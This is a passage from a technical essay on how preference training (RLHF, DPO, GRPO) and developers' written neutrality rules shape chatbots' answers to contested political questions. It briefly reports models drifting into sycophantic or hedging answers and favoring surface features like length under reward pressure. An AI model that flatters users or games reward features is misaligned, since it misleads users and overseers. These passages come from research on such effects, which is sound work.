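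The value 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. Every extra token lowers that sum. If each token lowers it by 1, an α of 0.57 would take 28 points of reward away from an answer 50 tokens longer. Raters would then almost never choose a longer answer, but in practice they often do.

For two answers of 200 tokens each, the whole-answer difference is 200 times the average difference, so the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The table shows how this correction changes the example at β = 0.1.

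| | γ | Both sides | Condemns | Defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0.57 put straight into the formula | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| α corrected for 200 tokens | 1.03 | 61% | 30% | 10% |

The corrected exponent is tiny, but typicality could still matter a lot. Suppose both-sides answers are more predictable than one-sided ones by 0.2 per token on average. With α at 0.57, they would earn 0.11 more reward, which at β = 0.1 would raise their share from 60% to 82%. This effect depends on how predictable the wording is, not on how often the position appears in the reference model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested poems, jokes and simulated conversations, among other things, but did not compare the predictability of balanced and one-sided answers.

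The example also treats each position as a single answer, although a model can word a position in many ways. If a reference model condemns the death penalty in 90% of its answers, spread evenly over 900 wordings, and gives one stock both-sides reply in the other 10%, each wording of the condemnation has a probability of 0.1%. Sharpening with γ = 2 then raises the stock reply from 10% to 92%. Whole-answer sharpening therefore favors positions the model words the same way each time, even if it takes another position more often.

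Two answers with equal correctness scores may also differ in value because one is clearer or more complete. Familiar wording probably makes some answers easier to follow, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. Length may account for another part, because the regression did not control for it. A contested prompt may also have no correct answer to match on.

Finally, the derivation uses one model for two jobs. HelpSteer's typicality scores come from a pretrained model, while the KL penalty usually refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the two differ, the optimum with a flat true value is

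π∗ ∝ π_SFT · π_pre^(α/β),

with π_SFT for the fine-tuned model and π_pre for the pretrained one. Suppose the pretrained model's probabilities for the three positions are 20%, 50% and 30%, and α/β is 1. Then the both-sides share falls from 60% to 40%. A taste for typical text strengthens the chatbot's both-sides habit only if the pretrained model finds that kind of answer typical as well.

### Preference collapse

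Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had explained earlier, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, how minority positions can disappear without any typicality bias. In the closed form, the reward gap between two answers A and B only multiplies the odds that the reference model gives them. At β = 1, the case used in the table, the multiplier is the odds that a rater prefers A to B.

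| Raters who prefer A | Reference model's share for A | Policy's share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 1% | 8% |

Xiao and colleagues think the policy should give each answer as often as raters prefer it, and they call the difference between these two rates a bias of the algorithm. This bias remains even if the reward model is perfect. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, so the policy practically ignores the people who prefer it.

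Dropping the KL penalty wouldn't solve this. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, a policy that maximizes only expected reward gives that answer every time. If the rewards are equal, every mixture of the two answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine which mixture training should produce.

To check for collapse in real models, the researchers drew two answers per prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. In Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and as Xiao and colleagues point out, they fall roughly exponentially with length, so a somewhat longer answer can be millions of times less probable. A position's probability is the sum over all the ways to word it, so the lopsided pairs don't show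 that either model gave some position almost no probability.

Their proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers. The version they tested applies this reward only to text that is reasonably probable under the reference model, because otherwise the model may write nonsense. It brought Llama-2-7B's choices closer to the reward model's preferences, and their measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57. On a contested prompt with a flat reward, this method would ideally make all sensible answers equally likely. But the positions would still get unequal shares of the probability if some can be worded in more ways than others.

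### Reward models have a starting point too

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and training it to output scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the scores keep traces of the original model. They had ten leading reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

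Reward models built on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships higher than those built on Llama did, while the Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that had the same developer and the same preference data. Variations of "Love" scored highest in the Gemma model, and variations of "Freedom" scored highest in the Llama model.

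The original language models differ in the same way in the probabilities they assign to these words, before and after instruction tuning. To see whether preference data removes this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly closed, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models from another group kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's method deliberately preserves more of the original model.

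A reward model could easily inherit a preference for some political positions in the same way, although one-word answers about love and freedom are very different from essays on the death penalty. Most preference datasets probably contain few contested prompts, and the reward model's starting point has more influence where votes are scarce. At β = 0.1, an inherited lead of 0.1 in reward for one position would multiply the policy's odds of taking it by about 2.7.

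If the policy and the reward model start from the same pretrained model, the same bias toward typical text can enter twice, through the KL penalty and through the reward. The result would have the same mathematical form as typicality bias even if no rater preferred typical text. This double effect can't explain the HelpSteer estimate, which comes from human ratings, but it could explain sharpening in a trained policy.

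### Where models lose their variety

A 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model lost more variety in its poems during supervised fine-tuning than during preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured variety on a scale where 100% is the maximum, and found that it fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The drop after DPO fits their theory that typicality bias narrows answers. But the larger drop happened before the model had learned from any comparison, which suggests that typicality bias was not the main cause.

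Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran a broader version of this test on Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version is trained to reason before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

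| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Think's supervised examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct started from the Think model, whose answers had already become less varied, and regained much of the lost variety through supervised fine-tuning, so this stage can increase variety as well as reduce it.

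On PRISM's questions about values, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety. But a separate test for contradictions between answers suggests that they still expressed conflicting positions, which could be real variety or mere inconsistency. Instruct's answers conflicted less. A drop in the variety of wording doesn't establish a drop in the variety of positions.

Some researchers blame the training objective instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the narrowing, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even with the KL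 penalty, the objective often has a concentrated optimum, especially when the penalty is weak and correct answers all earn the same reward.

This is compatible with the flat-reward result, since a concentrated reference model gives a concentrated policy, and a weak penalty magnifies the effect of any small reward gap that remains. The Olmo results suggest that reinforcement learning need not narrow answers much in practice. Think and Instruct had no KL penalty at that stage, yet their average variety changed by only 4 or 5 points. However, the rewards were mostly for verifiable tasks, and the effect could be large where they applied directly. On school mathematics, Instruct lost 37% of the pretrained model's variety at this stage.

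Language models don't always start out too narrow, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and compares that with the rate for two people's answers. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human responses brought all four close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started with more varied solutions than people, and fine-tuning reduced that variety. Fine-tuning on enough real opinions can apparently give a reference model a realistic spread of opinions, and by the closed form a flat reward would then preserve that spread.

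Typicality bias could also grow over time if language models learned to prefer predictable text and then supplied the labels for new reward models. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether models learn this preference. They took two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the models from each training stage write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

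Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with a model from the other family, they became 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, and nearly all of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories, and no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable story. With only ten writing prompts, the estimate is imprecise, and an increase of up to about 5 points is possible for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

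## How the training algorithm scales small reward differences

Stopping early and rescaling the rewards can both leave a trained model far from the closed-form optimum. Both matter on contested prompts, where different answers may get almost the same reward. Depending on the algorithm, a reward gap of 0.01 in favor of longer answers can leave answer lengths close to the reference model's or make almost every answer long.

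### Small differences in reward produce small updates

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the answers score nearly the same, those distances are tiny and the update is too small to change the policy much.

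*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences by reward variance, the variance of the scores among answers that the policy writes to one prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If every gap between scores shrinks by a factor of 100, V shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and this lower bound on the time grows about 22-fold. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly later in training.

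A reward model can therefore rank answers perfectly and still improve the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. One ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly but spread their scores further apart. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data.

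The theorem uses an average over all prompts, so it doesn't imply that a model's answers to one contested prompt stay put. If most other prompts have clear winners, the model keeps changing, and the changes can carry over. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a bound for a single prompt x:

size of the gradient from the reward ≤ √V(x) · C.

Here V(x) is the reward variance on that prompt, and C depends on the policy but not on the rewards. If the reward gaps on one prompt are 100 times smaller than on another and C is similar, the bound is also 100 times smaller.

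The gradient from the KL penalty doesn't shrink when a prompt's rewards vary less. Wang and colleagues trained small models on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks, then sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew with the variance. The combined gradient from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, was about the same in all six groups, so it was larger than the reward gradient where the variance was lowest. At the start of training, the KL gradient is zero because the policy still matches the reference model. On a prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards, the KL penalty mainly resists changes caused by training on other prompts.

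Wang and colleagues connect low reward variance to what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning stays fluent and varied but hardly depends on the problem. A model trained only on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A model trained on the lowest quarter solved 11.0%, and its reasoning was harder to match to its puzzle. A stock both-sides reply that would fit almost any political question looks a lot like such a template. But the experiments used tasks with checkable goals, so they don't establish that stock replies arise the same way.

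### What changes when GRPO divides by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, rescales the rewards for each prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective, but subtracting the mean is mostly harmless for an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer separately. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the subtraction matches a standard unbiased method up to a constant factor.

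Suppose four answers to a question about cooking get rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.118, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Suppose four answers about the death penalty get 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The mean is 1.015 and the standard deviation is 0.01118, so the advantages are the same. If the second set of rewards differs only because the reward model gives slightly higher rewards to longer answers, length gets as much weight in training as a real difference in quality.

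Dividing rewards by a small standard deviation also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty after computing the advantages, so the division enlarges the reward gaps but not the penalty. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation s has about the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient β by s. If s is 0.011, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.0011.

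The effect depends on what else makes rewards vary within the group. Suppose the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, long answers earn 0.01 more reward, and β is 0.1. Rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to length, in no pattern the policy can learn. With large groups and enough training, the share of long answers would be as follows:

| Standard deviation from everything but length | Long answers without division | Long answers with division |
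|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 62% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore amplifies the effect of surface features most when little else separates the answers. This applies to a contested prompt only if the reward model scores the opposing essays about equally. The tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 found that reward models often give divisive pairs widely different scores. A group with wide gaps already has a large standard deviation, so dividing by it adds little, and whatever produced the gaps would strongly influence training with or without the division.

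### Random noise and a steady preference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the danger by treating each reward as the answer's true value plus an error. When the true values are far apart, the division mostly rescales real differences, but when they are close together it magnifies the errors.

A test of this compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with and without the division. The training used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, eight answers per prompt and a Bradley–Terry reward model. GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks.

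| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.74% | 52.57% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | 57.01% | 61.18% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The two AlpacaEval figures rose by about the same amount, so longer answers probably don't explain the improvement. The intervals around the two creative-writing figures overlap slightly. The model gave 5.28 distinct answers before either kind of training, so dropping the division recovered very little of the lost variety. On mathematics problems, where each answer received a reward of exactly 0 or 1, the division had little effect.

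Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the noise in a GRPO update. Let K be the number of answers in the group, τ² the variance of the random part of the reward, and V the total reward variance. The average squared error in the gradient is at least

(1/K) · (τ²/V) · S,

where S is the average squared size of an answer's own gradient. With τ² fixed at 0.01, the ratio τ²/V is about 0.01 when the real differences have a variance of 1, and 0.5 when they have a variance of 0.01. The ratio can't go above 1, because V includes the noise. It reaches 1 when nothing separates the answers except noise, and GRPO then makes an update of the usual size in a random direction.

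Random pushes mostly cancel over many groups. Wang and colleagues show that after T independent updates that average zero, the expected squared distance from the starting point is proportional to T, so the typical distance grows only as √T. A steady preference moves the model a distance proportional to T. If each random push has size 1 and the reward model's preference for length adds 0.1 per step in one direction, each has moved the model by about 10 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes have moved it by about 100 and the preference for length by 1,000.

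Reward-model errors count as random here only if they follow no pattern. The reward model always gives the same text the same score, and if it consistently scores headings 0.01 too high, sampling more groups will only make the policy more certain to favor headings. The surface weights that come from raters or ordinary prompts are consistent errors like this one, or shared tastes with the same effect.

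Dividing by the spread can shift a model's output in a consistent direction. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, with rewards designed to be highest when the model reports its honest probabilities. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and their scores got steadily worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for how faithfully its stated confidence reflects its uncertainty by 0.06.

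Other comparisons found no benefit from removing the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps with each of four variants of GRPO, and the results were within 4 percentage points of one another. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, Wang and colleagues found that a version of GRPO that omits the division reached a success rate of only 23.2%, compared with 70.9% for standard GRPO, though the two were about equal on three other tasks. Success in the game is all or nothing, so when only one attempt out of many in a group succeeds, the small spread in rewards reflects a real difference, and enlarging that difference can help.

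None of these experiments measured contested prompts separately. The WildChat test is the closest to ordinary chatbot training, but its benchmarks measure quality and variety, not how often the model uses a surface feature. A more direct test would train a policy on a reward model with a known small bonus for length, with and without the division, and compare answer lengths on contested and ordinary prompts.

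### When the reward is a share of the vote

A developer could avoid picking a single winner when people disagree by rewarding each answer with the share of people who approve of it. But dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can undo this. If a group contains two answers with 51% and 49% approval, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the split had been 100 to 0.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for models that recommend films and books. Several people replied to each Reddit request, and they seldom named the same titles. When the reward is the share of people who named a title, the division can magnify one person's vote by a factor of up to the number of people. With 40 people, a title that one person suggested can then earn the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested.

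In one run with this reward, the KL divergence from the reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with the same reward once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, and dividing by each group's spread even helped. They therefore treat the magnified vote as a worst case. Differing tastes in films are also easier to reconcile than opposed political convictions, since a list can include something for everyone.

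In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to choose each option as often as people do on survey questions where people disagree. Their reward for an answer is twice the share of people who give it, minus the share of the model's other answers in the group that match it. The subtraction should stop the model from giving the most popular answer every time.

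Subtracting the group mean can cancel that protection. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, and the model writes two answers per question. If both answers are the same, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing. If they differ, yes gets a reward of 1.2 and no gets 0.8, so training always pushes the model toward yes. In an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, GRPO with two answers per question collapsed onto the majority opinion, and its squared error relative to human opinion rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer for its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

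The collapse happened without division by the spread, so removing that step doesn't guarantee that minority opinions survive. It also happened without a KL penalty, which could have limited it. The result applies to rewards that depend on the other answers in the group. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Variants that treat small gaps differently

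Several versions of GRPO change the division by the group's standard deviation or select which groups to use. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops this division and also a division by answer length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Batch-level scaling divides by the standard deviation across many prompts, so a group with small reward gaps keeps small advantages.

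The next table applies these rules to the two groups of four answers above, assuming they make up the whole batch. It shows the advantage of the highest-scoring answer in each group.

| Method | Rewards from 1.00 to 1.03 | Rewards from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.015 | 1.50 |
| Divide by each group's spread (GRPO) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Discard groups with identical rewards, then divide (DAPO) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
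| Divide by the whole batch's spread | 0.019 | 1.90 |
| Discard groups with low variance, then divide (RAGEN-2) | discarded | 1.34 |

DAPO's filter removes many groups when rewards are 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight answers per problem, 44% of groups in a large mathematics dataset would be all right or all wrong. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of groups with no usable signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved. But reward models output decimals, and two different essays almost never get exactly the same score. The filter would therefore keep nearly every contested prompt, however small the score differences.

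Wang and colleagues' filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps only those that account for most of the total. It would probably discard a contested prompt with nearly flat rewards, so the model would learn nothing directly from that prompt. The model's answers to that prompt would still change as training on other prompts changed its general style.

*EFRame* (2025) notes that when every answer in a group to a mathematics problem is correct, or every answer is wrong, a small additional reward for brevity or formatting determines all the advantages. A developer who adds a length penalty to counter a reward model's bias toward long answers could create the same situation on a contested prompt.

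*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains models on moral arguments, does not divide the main reward by its spread within the group, but it does divide the length penalty by the spread of lengths. An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore gets the same penalty whether that means 3 extra tokens or 300. If the arguments are equally strong, only the length penalty differs, so training always favors the shorter answer.

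Rewards within a group can also become nearly equal because training has made the answers alike. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to make a model less sycophantic. Without a minimum length, the model settled on short, hedging answers that averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Once all the answers in a group hedge in the same way, their rewards barely differ, and the model gets little information from training about which alternative would be better. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand and a stronger KL penalty prevented this. The rewards were designed to counter sycophancy, so an ordinary reward model might not lead to the same hedging, but the case shows how a model can get stuck hedging without any rater preferring it.

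### A separate effect of answer length

Standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer both have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.0025. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes low-scoring answers grow longer, and makes high-scoring answers grow shorter because short ones get more weight per token. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers to mathematics problems stopped growing and the model reasoned about as well as before. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO.

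Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute this explanation because a longer answer also has more tokens that contribute to the total, so dividing by length need not favor it. They expect the same pattern because a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including the one that ends it, which makes the model more likely to keep writing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) agrees with Liu, Chen and colleagues on the cause. In its experiments, a simpler method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer output than one that trained only on correct answers, but either explanation would predict this result.

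If scores on a contested prompt are unrelated to stance or form, these effects should roughly cancel, because every kind of answer would score above average as often as below it. If essays on one side consistently scored slightly lower, that side's essays would tend to grow longer and the other side's shorter. Dividing by the spread of scores would strengthen that tendency, even if the difference in scores was tiny.

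Fatemi and colleagues also ran GRPO on problems that the model never solved, so every answer earned the same reward. Only the KL penalty remained active, yet the shortest answers became much shorter. In theory, the penalty alone should keep answers at the reference model's usual lengths. Practical details of training can apparently change a model's style even when no answer earns more reward than another.

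### What developers are known to use

Large developers have published only some details of their training methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe GRPO and its variants as standard choices, citing reports from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the French company Mistral for batch-level scaling. These citations don't establish how the companies train their current chatbots to handle political questions, because a developer can use one algorithm for mathematics and another for general conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published which variant, if any, they use to train for political questions.

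DPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation because it compares fixed pairs of responses. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both used DPO in their preference stage, so this kind of scaling can't explain their style changes during that stage.

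## Developers' written rules on political balance

A model may present both sides of the death penalty debate because its developer asked for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all test their models for political neutrality, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. When raters' opinions cancel out, developers could still use a written rule to reward balanced answers.

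### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to handle contested topics. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so the model should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

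When a topic has several significant views, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each. Views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence should get more space. OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as a kind of agenda. Because endorsements and refusals are both ruled out, a both-sides answer is almost the only option on a contested prompt.

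Balance is a default that people can change. A user can ask for an argument for one side, and a company that builds a product on the model can tell it to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, while the model may adapt its tone and style to cues in the conversation.

The wording above comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026 but mentioned no change to political balance in its *Model Release Notes* summaries. The August update did clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect answers to loaded political questions.

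### Neutrality tests and the government's order

In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted by using neutrality evaluations to tune their models, citing OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI had already published its first Model Spec, a set of written rules for its models, in 2024. But the order gives any company that sells to the government a commercial reason to keep its models' answers balanced.

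In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the stated aim is that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The test uses roughly 500 prompts, which cover about 100 topics from five ideological perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A language model grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
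- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering the sides unequally
- refusing without good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. AiNews reported in *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* that each prompt came with a reference answer that followed the Model Spec. MediaPost reported that when bias appeared, it was often a personal opinion, unequal coverage or emotional language that amplified the user's slant. A calm answer that presents both sides fairly avoids all of these. None of the five faults concerns length, layout or stock phrases.

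According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic uses a "constitution" of behavioral principles to train its Claude models. Anthropic tests for political bias by pairing answers to requests from opposing political sides and having a language model grade each pair for even-handedness.

Stray and colleagues criticize all three companies' evaluations because the companies keep much of the method private and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "neutral". The evaluations also measure only liberal or conservative slant in the American sense, and they don't include the opinions of people on each side about the answers. A model tuned to pass such a test learns the grader's idea of balance, which may differ from the public's.

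### How a rule becomes a reward

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the intended behavior but not the training method. How much each stage of training contributes to balance is therefore not public. A rule could influence the model through the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the instructions to raters, the reward or the system prompt.

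Developers can build balance into the reference model by writing or selecting balanced examples for supervised fine-tuning. If raters then split evenly, preference training leaves that balance in place. Using such examples to raise the share of both-sides answers from 10% to 90% has the same effect on the optimal policy as a reward gap of β · ln 81, or 0.44 at β = 0.1.

Instructions to raters work by giving both camps the same criterion. In the earlier example, raters choose without error and a both-sides answer wins half its comparisons with either one-sided answer. If a share q of the raters in each camp follow a guideline to prefer the both-sides answer, and the rest vote as before, that answer wins (1 + q)/2 of these comparisons.

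| Raters who follow the guideline | Balanced answer wins | Learned reward gap | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 |

Votes between the two one-sided answers still cancel out, so the guideline favors balance without favoring either position. Even if raters follow it only partly, the effect is large, because no other raters have instructions to prefer one-sided answers.

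Developers can also replace the raters with a language model that reads the rule and chooses the better answer, or scores each answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. The model applies the same document to every comparison, so there are no opposing groups of raters whose votes could cancel out. If human votes give every answer the same reward and a balance criterion adds w to the score of every balanced answer, a balanced answer scores w higher than a one-sided one.

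A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights or add a reward. It works because earlier training rewarded the model for following instructions, and raters who disagree about the death penalty can still agree on whether an answer followed the prompt. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

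A developer can train the effect of a prompt that asks for balance into the model by generating answers with the prompt, then fine-tuning the model on those answers without it. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but the commitment still allows it to use them to promote balance.

### Turning Claude's constitution into adjustable weights

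Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) built a reward of this kind and tested what happens when a developer changes it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of specific behaviors, each with a scoring scale and a quotation from the passage it came from. After several rounds of revision, the rubric had 329 items. The experiments used 89 of them, mostly those on which the candidate answers differed enough to be informative.

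The researchers replaced an early item measuring political balance with two items, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. A single balance score can't distinguish an answer that argues neither side from one that argues both well, because both are equally balanced.

To set the starting weights, they used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate answers on the 89 items. It then read the whole constitution, picked the candidate that best fit its principles, removed that one and picked again until it had ranked them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores:

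r(x, y) = w · g(x, y),

where g holds the scores and w the weights. The researchers chose the weights that best predict the rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to exp(r) among the answers that remain.

They then changed the weights on the two political items by hand. Call the strength of the change λ. The new reward is

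r′ = r + (λ/2) · s · (g_right − g_left),

where s is the standard deviation of the original reward across the political candidates. At λ = 1, an answer that scores two levels higher on right-leaning than on left-leaning argument gains one standard deviation. An answer that scores the same on both gains nothing, however large λ is.

The political test used 2,000 generated questions about 25 American topics, with equal numbers worded to lean left, lean right or be neutral. For each of 1,000 training questions, the researchers picked the candidate answer with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. They then tested on 200 new questions about the 18 training topics and 200 about seven topics kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. A language model rated each answer from −3 to +3 on whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it better.

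Raising λ made all three models' answers more conservative, including on the excluded topics. The shifts covered about the same range as the differences among the existing open and commercial models that Gaebler and colleagues tested for comparison. The Gemma and Qwen versions reached or passed both ends of that range. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models did worse than the originals. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the models' answers to dangerous requests were.

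A developer can change a model's political answers substantially by editing two numbers, without collecting new votes. That makes it plausible that a rule in favor of balance could do the same, but the experiment didn't test balance directly. The judge measured which side would like an answer better, so an average of zero can come from balanced answers or from an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing ones.

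The two-item design also has no term for balance. If both items have a weight of 0.1, an answer that scores 2 on each side gets 0.4, and so does one that scores 4 on one side and 0 on the other. To reward balance, a developer would have to add something like a penalty on the difference between the two scores.

The researchers trained on the best answers from a fixed pool, with one run per setting, and didn't use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing new answers that score higher, so it might expose weaknesses in the rubric that a fixed pool doesn't.

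### Whether the rule came before the behavior

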